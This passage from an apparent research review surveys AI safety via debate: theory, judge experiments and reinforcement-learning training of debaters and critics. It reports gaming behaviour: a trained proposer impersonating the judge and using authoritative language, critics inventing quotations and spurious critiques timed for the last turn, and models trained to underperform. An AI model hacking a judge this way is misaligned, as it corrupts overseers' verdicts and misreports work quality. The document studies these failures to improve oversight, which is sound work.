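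Irving and colleagues call these results analogies, since no real system will solve every problem in PSPACE. They mean that a weak judge need not limit what debate can settle, provided the judge is right about the last claim and both agents play perfectly. Go meets the first condition, since a beginner who can count the score can tell which of two experts won. Self-play does not guarantee the second. It made KataGo superhuman but not perfect, and the copies it played against did not exploit its mistakes with rings of stones. Go also suits debate unusually well because it is a two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) points out that few problems start out this way.

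### An experiment with hidden pixels

Irving and colleagues tested debate on handwritten digits from MNIST. Two agents could see a digit that the judge could not. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing one non-black pixel each. They could not lie about a pixel, but they could choose misleading ones. After four or six pixels, the judge decided which of the two digits fitted better. The judge was a frozen neural network that had learned to recognise digits from a few random pixels.

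The agents chose each move with a search program that tried 10,000 possible continuations against the judge, and they did no learning. The scoring favored the liar, because the researchers played nine games for each image, one for each wrong digit, and counted the image as a win for the liar if any of the nine lies succeeded.

| Pixels revealed | Judge on random pixels | Debate, liar commits to no digit | Debate, liar commits to a digit |
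|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Commitment mattered because the honest agent could then choose pixels that ruled out one lie. The comparison with random pixels is weaker evidence that an opponent helps, since an honest agent choosing pixels alone might have done as well.

The successful lies were also concentrated on a few digits. The judge's errors on random pixels were fairly scattered, but in the debates the liar mostly succeeded by passing off other digits as an 8 or a 9, for instance a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9, so the search had found the judge's weak points. Irving and colleagues think the rules probably caused this concentration. An honest agent could have disproved an 8 by revealing a black pixel where an 8 would have a white one, but the rules did not allow agents to reveal black pixels.

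A later post, *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, repeats the experiment with a better comparison. In *consultancy*, a single advocate addresses the judge with no opponent. With a frozen judge, accuracy fell under consultancy as the advocate grew more capable but stayed level under debate. This fits the robustness reading. But debate barely beat an average of the judge's verdicts over many random sets of pixels, and when the judge trained too, debate was about as good as consultancy. The post concludes that the opponent mostly limited reward hacking, and that the narrowing the theory describes contributed little.

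### Flaws that neither side can find

In the prime-counting game, Bob needs to know which half Alice has miscounted, and the theory allows him unlimited computing power to find out. Without it, a debater can face an *obfuscated argument*, a problem Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described in 2020. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false but can't say which step is wrong, and the dishonest debater may not know either.

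In an invented example, Alice and Bob debate whether a 600-digit number is prime. It is the product of two large primes, and fast tests can show that it isn't prime without finding its factors. Alice claims that it is prime because no smaller number divides it. She splits the possible factors up to its square root into two ranges and says neither contains a factor. One of them does, but Bob doesn't know which, so he has to guess, and guess again each time she splits the range he chose. The game takes roughly 1,000 rounds, and after only 20, his chance of having guessed right every time is about one in a million. At the end, the judge divides the number by the last candidate, correctly finds that it isn't a factor, and Alice wins.

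The judge made no error in this example, and the narrowing that helped Bob with prime counting now works against him. He could still win by explaining the fast test, if the rules allowed it and the judge could follow. Winning is harder when the honest side's knowledge has no such short justification, for example when it comes from long experience with similar problems.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, addresses part of the problem with debates designed so that an honest debater can win using limited computation, even if the dishonest one has vastly more. In such a debate, the side arguing for the correct answer has a strategy with the larger expected payoff. Obfuscated arguments remain a problem for questions where the honest side cannot build and defend any argument within that limit.

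In 2025, the same researchers, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, proposed a different form of debate in *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate*. Alice, the *prover*, breaks her claim into smaller claims. Bob, the *estimator*, says how probable each of them is, instead of having to find the flaw. Alice then picks one of his estimates and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

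Suppose Alice's argument has 100 necessary steps, one of which is false. Bob can't tell which, so he gives each a 99% chance of being true. If the steps were independent, the chance that all 100 hold would be about 37%, so Bob has cast doubt on the conclusion without finding the error. Alice can gain only by correcting one of his estimates, and if she doesn't know where the error is either, she has no good way to choose which one.

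The same numbers show why the method needs an assumption. If all 100 steps were true, a dishonest Bob could still give each one a probability of 99%. Alice would gain little by correcting any one of these estimates, since each is nearly right, but together they would make a sound conclusion look doubtful. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume *stability*, roughly meaning that small changes in the estimates make little difference to the conclusion. Under this assumption, they prove that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as the opponent uses. An argument with several independent lines of support satisfies the assumption more easily than a long chain in which every step must hold. Nobody has established how many important arguments are stable.

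### Tests with language models that did not train to debate

The theory also assumes that the judge decides the final claim correctly. Researchers began testing debate with fallible judges by hiding information from them. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), by Khan and colleagues, two language models argued for different answers to a question about a science-fiction story that they could read and the judge could not. In the consultancy version, one model argued for one of the two answers while the judge asked questions. Debate helped both human and model judges more than consultancy did.

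Part of this advantage came from the hidden text, because an opponent could quote passages the judge could not otherwise see. The advantage shrank when judges could read the text themselves. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also tested tasks such as mathematics and coding, where the judge has the whole problem but is weaker than the debaters. On those tasks, debate did little better than a judge answering without help.

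Consultancy can also be an unfairly weak comparison when researchers assign the consultant's position, because the consultant must sometimes defend an answer it would not have chosen. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, let their consultant defend its own solution. In the debate version, a critic read the same solution, chose whether to agree with it and argued accordingly. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct.

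The judges' score was macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones. A judge that accepted all of Claude Opus 4.6's solutions to the logic puzzles would be right 60.8% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only 0.378. Debate beat consultancy in three of five pairings of debater and judge. A follow-up post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, added three pairings on mathematics.

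| Task | Debater and judge | Solution alone | Consultancy | Debate | Accuracy gain over consultancy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 | 10.8 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 | 10.9 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 | 7.6 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 | 1.3 |
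| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 | 0.6 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 | 2.5 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 | 5.0 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 | 1.5 |

The gains in accuracy are statistically clear in five of the eight rows. The exceptions are gpt-oss on code and the smaller Qwen pair on both tasks. In mathematics, however, all three judges did worse with a consultant than with the solution alone. The gpt-oss judge did no better with a debate than with no argument, so its gain over consultancy comes from the harm the consultant did. Where debate helped on code and logic, it was mainly because judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong solutions, while rejecting about as many correct ones as before. Rebuttals after the first critique made no measurable difference.

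Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions to explain why debate failed in two of their first five pairings and worked in the others. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge has to check the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Neither condition held in the two failed pairings, so the data can't separate their effects. The researchers present this explanation as a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairings.

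The later post casts doubt on how much checking the judges did. The Qwen3.5-35B judge had a recall of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Critics probably make their mistakes on harder problems, which would explain some of the drop, but Elasky and colleagues still think the judges were probably mostly accepting what the critic said without checking it. That works well when the critic is honest and knows more than the judge, but it would leave the judge with no defence against the bullying critic in the introduction.

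A commenter on the post objected that the setup was a form of assisted grading rather than adversarial debate. The researchers agreed that it was not adversarial and said they planned to test both formats under training. Because nothing rewarded their critic for lowering the proposer's score, the results provide little evidence about the effect of an opponent rewarded for winning, though they are good evidence that a capable second opinion helps a weak judge.

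### Human judges and model judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) assigned each debater a side to defend. The questions concerned ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, with three turns of up to 100 words each. The study included 507 people. Roughly half of the judges began with a false general belief about the topic, and most judges answered both before and after the arguments.

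Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate on the question they were answering, and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who questioned a consultant. The rise after debate is statistically significant, but the evidence that debate works better than consultancy is weaker. The debate group started well below the other groups, which were all near 50%, so part of its rise may be regression to the mean. The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 people, and with groups that small, chance alone would produce at least as large a gap between the two final figures about one time in four.

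Model judges gave mixed results. The table shows some that received no instruction to hold a particular belief.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma-3-4B are statistically significant. The researchers also instructed models to start from a true or a false belief. With a false starting belief, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% after a debate, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%.

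Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge new information. The stronger models probably knew most of the facts already, which left an opponent little to add. This would also explain why judges gained more when the researchers hid the story from them. But it can't explain why Gemma-3-4B fell to chance, since that judge had plenty to learn. The researchers suspect that the weakest models could not evaluate the arguments.

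### Rhetoric that sways the judge

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when one side sets out to exploit the judges' biases, which the debaters in these earlier studies did not do. They had language models write debates about four detective stories, with one side accusing the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. They then had one side's speeches rewritten to use one of four techniques: anchoring the reader on an early idea, adding length, committing logical fallacies, or using jargon. In half the cases, the rewritten speeches were the truthful side's. Each of 369 people read one debate and chose a suspect.

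The rewriting moved verdicts toward the side that used it by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The separate estimates ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, though none was statistically significant. The researchers had kept a rewritten debate only if it swayed at least one of six language models toward the rewritten side and none away from it, so the effect may be larger than that of ordinary rhetoric. But training a debater to win would apply a similar and probably stronger filter.

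These techniques helped honest and dishonest speakers alike, so they don't by themselves give liars an advantage. They weaken the link between winning and being right, and favour whichever side is more willing to use them. Recognising the technique may have helped people resist it. The 88 people who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others.

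People were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to speaking order. However, each story kept the same order in all its versions, and only two stories had each order, so one pair of stories may have been harder. The two figures average about 52%, hardly better than guessing between the two suspects. Among people who explained their choice, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, and the others 46%. Asking judges to look for such evidence might help, but the study did not test this.

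### Systematic errors and juries

Irving and colleagues worried from the start that people might believe whatever they wanted to hear. They suggested, among other things, a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges. Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) also argue for juries, as a response to *judge hacking*, which is reward hacking that targets a judge's systematic errors. As Carro and colleagues summarise the argument, these errors could let a dishonest debater win, and diverse juries might reduce the risk.

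Systematic errors are a particular danger when a debate narrows to one claim, because the debaters influence which claim that is. Suppose a judge is wrong about 1% of possible final claims, and a dishonest debater can steer the debate toward any of 100 of them. If the errors are independent, there is a 63% chance that the judge is wrong about at least one of the 100. The judge's average accuracy of 99% gives little protection against a debater who can find such a claim.

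A jury helps only if most of its members are right about the claim. The table shows how often a majority of independent judges would be right.

| Chance that each judge is right | Three judges | Seven judges |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78% | 87% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 22% | 13% |

A larger jury improves the result in the first row and worsens it in the last, which is the case a dishonest debater would try to steer the argument toward. Judges who all make the same errors do no better than one judge. Diversity among the judges helps because most of them are then less likely to be wrong about the same claim.

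Carro and colleagues tested several kinds of jury. When they combined individual human verdicts by majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When they gave confident jurors' verdicts more weight, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion among the jurors after the debate did not improve accuracy further.

None of the voting schemes tested significantly improved model judges' accuracy, and neither did increasing the number of judges from three to seven. Discussion among seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 slightly lowered accuracy, from 50.9% to 48.1%, though the drop could be due to chance. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in a mixed panel of seven models with different assigned personas. In panels of three copies, the only judge with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while the only judge with the wrong answer gave it up 17.7% of the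 time. In the mixed panels, lone judges gave up wrong answers more often than right ones.

These results support the argument for diversity, although they can't separate the effect of different models from that of different personas. The debaters defended assigned statements rather than looking for claims that a jury would misjudge, so the tests measure how juries do on average questions. The case for juries depends on how they would do on the questions a dishonest debater would choose.

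### What debaters can learn from verdicts

Much of the theory assumes that the debaters already know how the judge will respond to each argument. In training, they have to learn this from the judge's verdicts. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem mathematically. In each round, a Proposer answers a question, the Proposer and a Responder give their arguments, and both see the verdict but never the correct answer. The paper measures success by how many wrong answers the Proposer gives over time.

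One of their examples shows how opposed debaters can learn less than cooperating ones. It has one special question, whose answer the debaters don't know, and endless ordinary questions, which everyone knows have the answer no. On the special question, the verdict always reveals the truth. On each ordinary question, the Proposer has two possible arguments. One wins whatever the Responder says, the other loses to the right reply, and nothing indicates which is which.

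Cooperating debaters can remember the first verdict on the special question, so they make at most one mistake. Opposed debaters try to limit how many debates they lose in the worst case. The Proposer's worst case is a long run of ordinary questions, where it always answers correctly but picks the losing argument half the time. A Proposer that guesses at random on the special question also loses at most half its debates. By this standard, it is as good as one that remembers the verdict, but half its answers will be wrong if the special question keeps coming up.

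The example is weaker evidence against opposition between debaters than it may seem. Opposed debaters could still learn the answer, since a Proposer that remembered the verdict would meet the same standard, but their objective doesn't require it. The result depends on judging them by their worst case, which practical training doesn't directly optimise.

Errors in the verdicts can do great damage even to cooperating debaters. In another example, the answer to every question is the same, but the debaters don't know whether it is yes or no. Each question has four possible exchanges of arguments, of which three lead the judge to the correct answer and one to the wrong answer. Debaters who choose exchanges at random get a correct verdict three times in four, so they can soon work out the answer. Lechner and colleagues show that these debaters can expect fewer than nine mistakes however long they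 continue.

Now suppose that in a third of the rounds, chosen at random, the verdict is wrong whatever the debaters say. The chance of a correct verdict falls to 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2, so the verdicts carry no information. If this lasts for 300 rounds, about 100 corrupted verdicts cause about 150 wrong answers.

Some problems are much more sensitive to corrupted verdicts. Lechner and colleagues construct problems where cooperating debaters make at most $d$ mistakes with perfect verdicts, but $k$ corrupted verdicts can cause a number of mistakes proportional to $k \times d$. They also give a strategy that makes at most $16kd$ mistakes in expectation on any problem that debaters can learn from perfect verdicts. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees a label after each prediction, $k$ false labels add only about $k$ mistakes, plus a term that grows more slowly. Debaters do worse partly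 because they never find out which of their answers were wrong.

Lechner and colleagues suggest that training cooperating agents may be a promising alternative to debate. But their theory assumes that cooperating debaters share the goal of getting the answer right. Designers use debate because they can't assume that, and two models trained to cooperate might also cooperate in misleading the judge.

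## Training models to debate

A debater that learns from a judge's verdicts may become more accurate or only more persuasive, and theory cannot determine which. Several teams have therefore trained or optimised language models on judges' verdicts and compared the results with known answers.

### Debaters with assigned sides

Anthropic (2023) described an early attempt to train the judge and the debaters together. The debaters learned what convinced the judge, while the judge learned which kinds of debate led it to accurate verdicts. The attempt did not significantly raise the judge's accuracy, as Arnesen, Rein and Michael note in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024).

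Arnesen and colleagues had more success with a judge that stayed fixed while the debaters trained. Two copies of an 8-billion-parameter model argued for different answers to a question about a story, and the judge saw only the parts of the story that they quoted. For each speech, the researchers sampled two versions, estimated how confident the judge would be in the speaker's answer after each, and trained the model towards the version with the higher estimate. The model's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points.

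Training a lone consultant in the same way did not make the judge more accurate. After training, debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story, whereas consultants quoted less and mostly repeated themselves in their second speech. The debaters' persuasiveness also carried over to a different judge much better than the consultants' did, apparently because the consultants had learned the quirks of the judge they trained with.

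Replies to the opponent seem to have contributed little. The judge was right 77% of the time after a debate and 75% of the time after reading two consultants who argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's speeches. With a single consultant it was right 68% of the time, so most of the benefit came from reading both sides.

Because the researchers assigned the sides, this training could not make a debater's own answers more accurate. In the later experiments, the proposer chooses its answer, so researchers can measure whether it learns to choose better ones.

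### A critic paid by the judge's votes

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained one model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, as both proposer and critic on competition mathematics. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that they never updated. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the validation problems, slightly more than the larger model did before training.

The proposer writes a solution, and the critic writes a short critique of it. The judge then votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. The proposer's reward is the share $r$ of votes in its favor, and the critic's is $1-r$, so a solution that wins six votes earns the proposer 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Both players can reason privately before they write.

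The researchers compared debate with two simpler kinds of training, which used no critic.

| Source of the reward | Runs | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution alone | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 4 | 74.7% |
| Program compares the answer with the reference | 1 | 77.3% |

Using a fallible judge in place of the reference answers cost 4.67 points of peak accuracy, and adding a critic recovered 2.11 of them:

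$$\frac{74.74-72.63}{77.30-72.63} = \frac{2.11}{4.67} \approx 45\%.$$

The reported confidence limits imply a range of very roughly 17% to 74% for that share. The real uncertainty is larger because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

When the proposer trained alone, accuracy peaked and then fell. With a critic, it levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed there, and the judge's verdicts remained about as well correlated with the truth as before. Designers without reference answers can't tell when accuracy peaks, so they can't stop training then. Comparing the peaks therefore makes training without a critic look better than it would be in practice.

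Debate may have delayed reward hacking only because it slowed all learning. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate by three quarters to keep two-player training stable, and only half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions. Slower learning is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the proposer in the debate runs reached a higher accuracy than the lone proposer ever did and kept it for more than half of training. Training a lone proposer at the lower rate would test this more directly.

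The researchers also looked for cycling, a problem in coevolution, by matching proposers against critics from slightly earlier and slightly later in training. Both players improved at first and then roughly stopped improving. There were no clear cycles, although matching players so close together in training could miss slow ones.

### What the two players learned

The lone proposer learned to write comments in which it pretended to be the judge or an opponent. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. It also relied on authoritative language and sometimes declared a problem flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

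Tricks like these can spread quickly because they work on almost any question, while a mathematical technique helps with only some. When Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of the data, the lone proposer's ability to convince the judge carried over to new problems better than mathematical skill did in the runs with reference answers.

With a critic present, the proposer did not develop the same hacks, though it still took shortcuts. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did later, even when its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions. Some of its objections were sound, such as pointing out a skipped step, but others were quibbles, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. In their post about the work, Kenton and colleagues write that the critic also used bold type and capitals and demanded that the judge reject the solution for its "catastrophic, irrefutable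 flaw".

The critic could be this aggressive without ruining the training because the researchers had limited the length of its critiques. They did this after preliminary runs in which long critiques won almost every debate. The main runs limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalized every excess word. At 150 words the critic became more emphatic and occasionally dominated, but accuracy held up.

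The limit also leaves the critic less room to explain a subtle error. That may matter little when one wrong line invalidates a solution, but a lot when the objection concerns, say, the design of an experiment.

An alternative is to reward the critic for helping the judge reach the right verdict. Kenton and colleagues tried this with reference answers and a fixed proposer, but the critic improved only slowly. It learned to classify solutions as correct or incorrect fairly well when its reward depended on its own classifications instead. The critic could tell good solutions from bad ones better than it could convey the difference, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were hard to change or too noisy to learn from.

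Two changes that involved no critic also failed. The proposer hacked the judge sooner when the judge compared two solutions instead of grading one. When the proposer had to write numbered steps of limited length, its accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster.

### A weaker judge and a right of reply

Kenton and colleagues repeated the experiment with a weakened judge, which had no private reasoning and fewer than 50 words for its verdict. Without a critic, the proposer hacked this judge very quickly. Adding a critic slowed the decline in accuracy, and letting the proposer reply to the critic slowed it further. With the reply, accuracy nearly matched what the ordinary judge had achieved with a single critique. The reply did not help the ordinary judge.

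The arguments were poor. Against the handicapped judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the question. The proposer replied with accusations and text in capital letters. Even so, the judge's verdicts were more informative with the reply than without it. One plausible reason is that the judge has the original solution, so a false quotation is easy to expose.

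Longer debates can also slow the debaters' learning. In September 2026, Brown, Kirch and colleagues reported on models that had learned, or been instructed, to underperform on some questions. Weaker judges slowed the models' recovery in one experiment, and longer debates slowed it in another. An extra turn may therefore help a weak judge reach better verdicts but make it harder for the debaters to learn from those verdicts.

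In a further test, Kenton and colleagues told both players to mislead the handicapped judge. The proposer soon ignored this instruction and solved the problems correctly because that was an easier way to win. The critic kept inventing errors, and the judge's verdicts got worse. The proposer still reached roughly the same peak accuracy as in debates without the instruction.

### Harsher critiques and better answers

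Wells and colleagues (2026), whose work Kenton and colleagues describe as concurrent, found the same combination without instructing any model to mislead. They trained one 30-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics as both proposer and critic, with an 8-billion-parameter model as judge. In the longer version of their debate, the proposer gave a solution, the critic criticized it, the proposer replied, and the critic responded.

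After about 50 training steps, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong language, for instance as incomplete or insufficient for a proof. Wells and colleagues call these *spurious critiques*. In the longer debates, the critic would first say that the solution appeared correct, then attack it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer answer. Yet the proposer's accuracy kept rising, and with the weaker judge it ended higher than that of a proposer trained without a critic.

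Both can happen because the training compares solutions with one another. For each problem, Wells and colleagues sampled eight debates and subtracted the proposer's average reward from its reward in each one. Training made solutions with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. The invented figures below assume that four of the eight solutions are correct.

| Critic | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Average | Correct solutions, relative to average | Wrong solutions, relative to average |
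|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | +0.30 | −0.30 |
| Harsh | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| Harsher still | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In the second row, as with the bullying critic in the introduction, the judge rejects most correct solutions but still accepts them more often than wrong ones. Subtracting the average removes any penalty that falls on all solutions equally, so the proposer's improvement depends only on the gap between the two acceptance rates.

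Nothing in the critic's reward preserves that gap. In the second row, the critic can gain at most another 0.10 from a wrong solution but 0.30 from a correct one, so the reward favors attacking the correct solutions that the judge still accepts. If the critic succeeds, training reaches the third row, where the proposer has no training signal left. Rising accuracy in a short run is therefore weak evidence that accuracy would keep rising in a longer one.

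Wells and colleagues blame two features of their debate. The critic always gains by persuading the judge that the solution is wrong and gets no reward for honesty, and the critic also speaks last. They suggest penalising the critic when the proposer shows that a critique is spurious, or having both players submit closing statements simultaneously. They also worry that each fix may only reveal a subtler way to cheat.

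Their diagnosis is plausible but incomplete. In Kenton and colleagues' main runs, the critic also spoke last and received a reward of $1-r$ whether or not it told the truth, yet the judge's verdicts stayed informative. The word limit and a more capable judge probably kept them informative. In Wells and colleagues' experiment, a stronger judge also delayed the problem without preventing it.

Kenton and colleagues also point out that the problems differed in difficulty. Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of its problems before training, and they limited its reasoning to 768 tokens (word fragments), which Kenton and colleagues consider an artificial handicap. Wells and colleagues present their results cautiously. The accuracy figures come from a single random seed, and the researchers had spent more effort on the prompts for debate than on the prompts for the comparison without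 a critic.

### Fixed critics and trained critics

A critic may help only because it gives the judge a second opinion. If so, designers could use an ordinary model as the critic instead of training one. Arcadia Alignment tested this by choosing among sampled solutions and critiques, without training either player.

If a pool holds $N$ critiques and the critic uses the most damaging of $m$ random draws, the critique with rank $k$ (where rank $N$ is the most damaging) has probability

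$$\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^m-\left(\frac{k-1}{N}\right)^m$$

of being the one it uses. The first term is the chance that no draw ranks above $k$, and the second is the chance that every draw ranks below it. With 50 critiques and ten draws, the critic uses the most damaging one only 18% of the time, but it uses one of the top five 65% of the time.

As described in the introduction, an ordinary critic reduced overfitting to the judge on programming problems, and a stronger one added nothing measurable. The researchers found the same pattern on formal proofs. On grid puzzles, optimising the critic again made no measurable difference, but choosing solutions by the judge's score alone raised accuracy by about 20 points, so a weak judge does not always mislead the search.

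When the researchers gave a lone proposer as many extra reasoning tokens as a debate would use, debate still did better on the programming problems and puzzles, though not on the proofs. On those first two tasks, then, the critic contributed more than extra text. A reply from the proposer also helped on those two tasks but hurt on the proofs. Elasky and colleagues found that replies had no measurable effect, and Kenton and colleagues found an effect only with a weakened judge, so the value of a reply seems to depend on both the task and the judge.

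Extra critiques can supply a more damaging attack or make the judge's score less noisy, and a follow-up comment on Arcadia Alignment's post separates these two effects. If the score for a solution typically varies by 0.2 from one critique to the next, the average over ten critiques varies by only about 0.06. In the follow-up, averaging over critiques helped a lot. Picking the most damaging one added little, except on programming problems when the proposer could reply.

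The overall result also hides differences between questions. A stronger critic helped on five of the ten programming problems, where the better critiques included an input that made the program fail. Optimising the critic made things worse on one problem, where even the strongest critic found no such input.

One published example shows how little the judge may check. The program had to calculate the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point of a star-shaped network, and it used a formula guessed from a single example. For a network with a centre and two end points, the formula gives 6. The program had a 59% chance of acceptance after a weak critique, which also gave 6 as the answer but dismissed the match as accidental. The chance fell to zero with a stronger critique that gave the answer as 4.

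The correct answer is 5. The walk reaches one end in one step, and every two steps after that give it an even chance of reaching the other, which takes four more steps on average. The stronger critic had found an input on which the program fails, but miscalculated the correct output. The judge had to answer with a single word, so it had no room to work through the arithmetic, and it accepted the critic's objection.

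Kenton and colleagues' preliminary experiments seem to contradict Arcadia Alignment. When they used a frozen model as the critic, results were similar to or worse than with no critic, and they concluded that training the critic alongside the proposer is essential. Their usual setups differed from Arcadia Alignment's in several ways that could matter.

| | Arcadia Alignment | Kenton and colleagues |
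|---|---|---|
| Optimisation of the proposer | Best of up to 20 samples | Many steps of reinforcement learning |
| Can a trick learned on one question spread to others? | No | Yes |
| Tasks | Programming, grid puzzles, formal proofs | Competition mathematics |
| Private reasoning by the proposer | No | Yes |
| Judge | Mostly one-word verdicts | Reasoned verdicts, averaged over eight votes |

The first two rows offer the most likely explanation. A fixed critic and a frozen judge together amount to one larger frozen evaluator. The proposer's expected score is then

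$$\bar S(x)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim c_0(x)}\,S(x,a),$$

where $c_0$ is the fixed critic, and nothing in this expression changes as the proposer learns. Selecting among 20 samples may be too weak to find the weaknesses of such an evaluator. Reinforcement learning searches much further, and it can discover a style of answer that the fixed critic never attacks well. A critic that trains too can respond to that style. In some of Arcadia Alignment's results, accuracy with a critic had begun to bend downwards under the strongest selection, which fits this account.

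The judge's format is a less likely explanation, because Arcadia Alignment got much the same results on programming problems when the judge could reason before giving its verdict. The critics may also have differed in skill. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. A fair test would train proposers on the same problems with no critic, a fixed critic or a trained critic, and continue until at least one proposer started to hack the judge.

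### Critics paid only for real flaws

Training the critic is safer when something checks its claims. In *RLAC*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a critic to name one specific test that an answer would probably fail, such as an input to a program. An external validator then runs the test. The critic gains reward only when the answer fails, and the model that wrote the answer gains reward when the critic can't find a failure. The critic gains nothing from harsh language, so its position resembles that of Hillis's parasites.

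Wu and colleagues report that trained critics did better than fixed ones under this arrangement, on tasks that included factual writing and programming. This agrees with Kenton and colleagues' preliminary result, though here a validator removes the main danger of training a critic. The validator also needs to check only the one claim the critic makes, such as one of 100 factual statements in a biography, so the method is usable where checking a whole answer would take too much work.

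In *Critique-RL*, Xi and colleagues (2026) address the critic's honesty in two stages. They first use fixed rules to reward the critic for telling good answers from bad ones. They then reward it when its advice helps another model improve an answer, while preserving the first skill. For a 7-billion-parameter model, they report gains of 9.02% on tasks like those in training and 5.70% on other tasks. This critic is more an assistant than an adversary, since it gets no reward for another model's failure.

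Both methods reward honesty, which Wells and colleagues' debates did not. But both need ground truth about the answer or the critic's claim, and debate is most useful when neither kind is available.

### Prover-estimator debate under reinforcement learning

In prover-estimator debate, an estimator assigns probabilities to a prover's claims instead of searching them for a flaw. This form of debate has strong theoretical guarantees, and Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models to play it in *When Debate Fails*. The questions were about long stories, and both players started from a 1-billion-parameter model. A stronger language model decided whether the final claims were true.

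The estimator was trained to minimise $(y-p)^2$, where $p$ is its probability for a claim and $y$ is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. An estimator that always outputs 0.5 has a loss of 0.25 whether the claim is true or false. Guan and Hou's estimator showed no steady improvement, and its estimates stayed near 0.5 in the sample debate they print. The prover's rewards were mostly negative, and its claims often had little to do with the larger claim they were supposed to support.

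Guan and Hou conclude that the players exploit the estimator's weaknesses or settle into uninformative strategies, and that the incentives in the theory do not translate into something models can learn. Their measurements support a weaker conclusion. The prover behaved almost the same as the original model, so it can't have learned much, including how to exploit the estimator. They updated the prover only every fifth iteration, so a run of 100 iterations included at most 20 updates.

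They argue that the failure is structural and not just a matter of scale, but they also list small models, short debates and limited computing power among the likely causes. Models with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better, and the largest took four days to complete 120 iterations. The theory also assumes that the prover can break a claim into relevant parts, which these provers often couldn't do. The experiment shows that the method is hard to get working with small models, but it doesn't test whether prover-estimator debate prevents obfuscated arguments, because the players never became good enough to construct any.

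### Tasks with known answers

Almost all of these experiments used tasks with checkable answers, mostly mathematics, programming and multiple-choice questions, so that researchers could measure whether the proposer was improving. But debate has been proposed for work such as open-ended research, where nobody has the answers.

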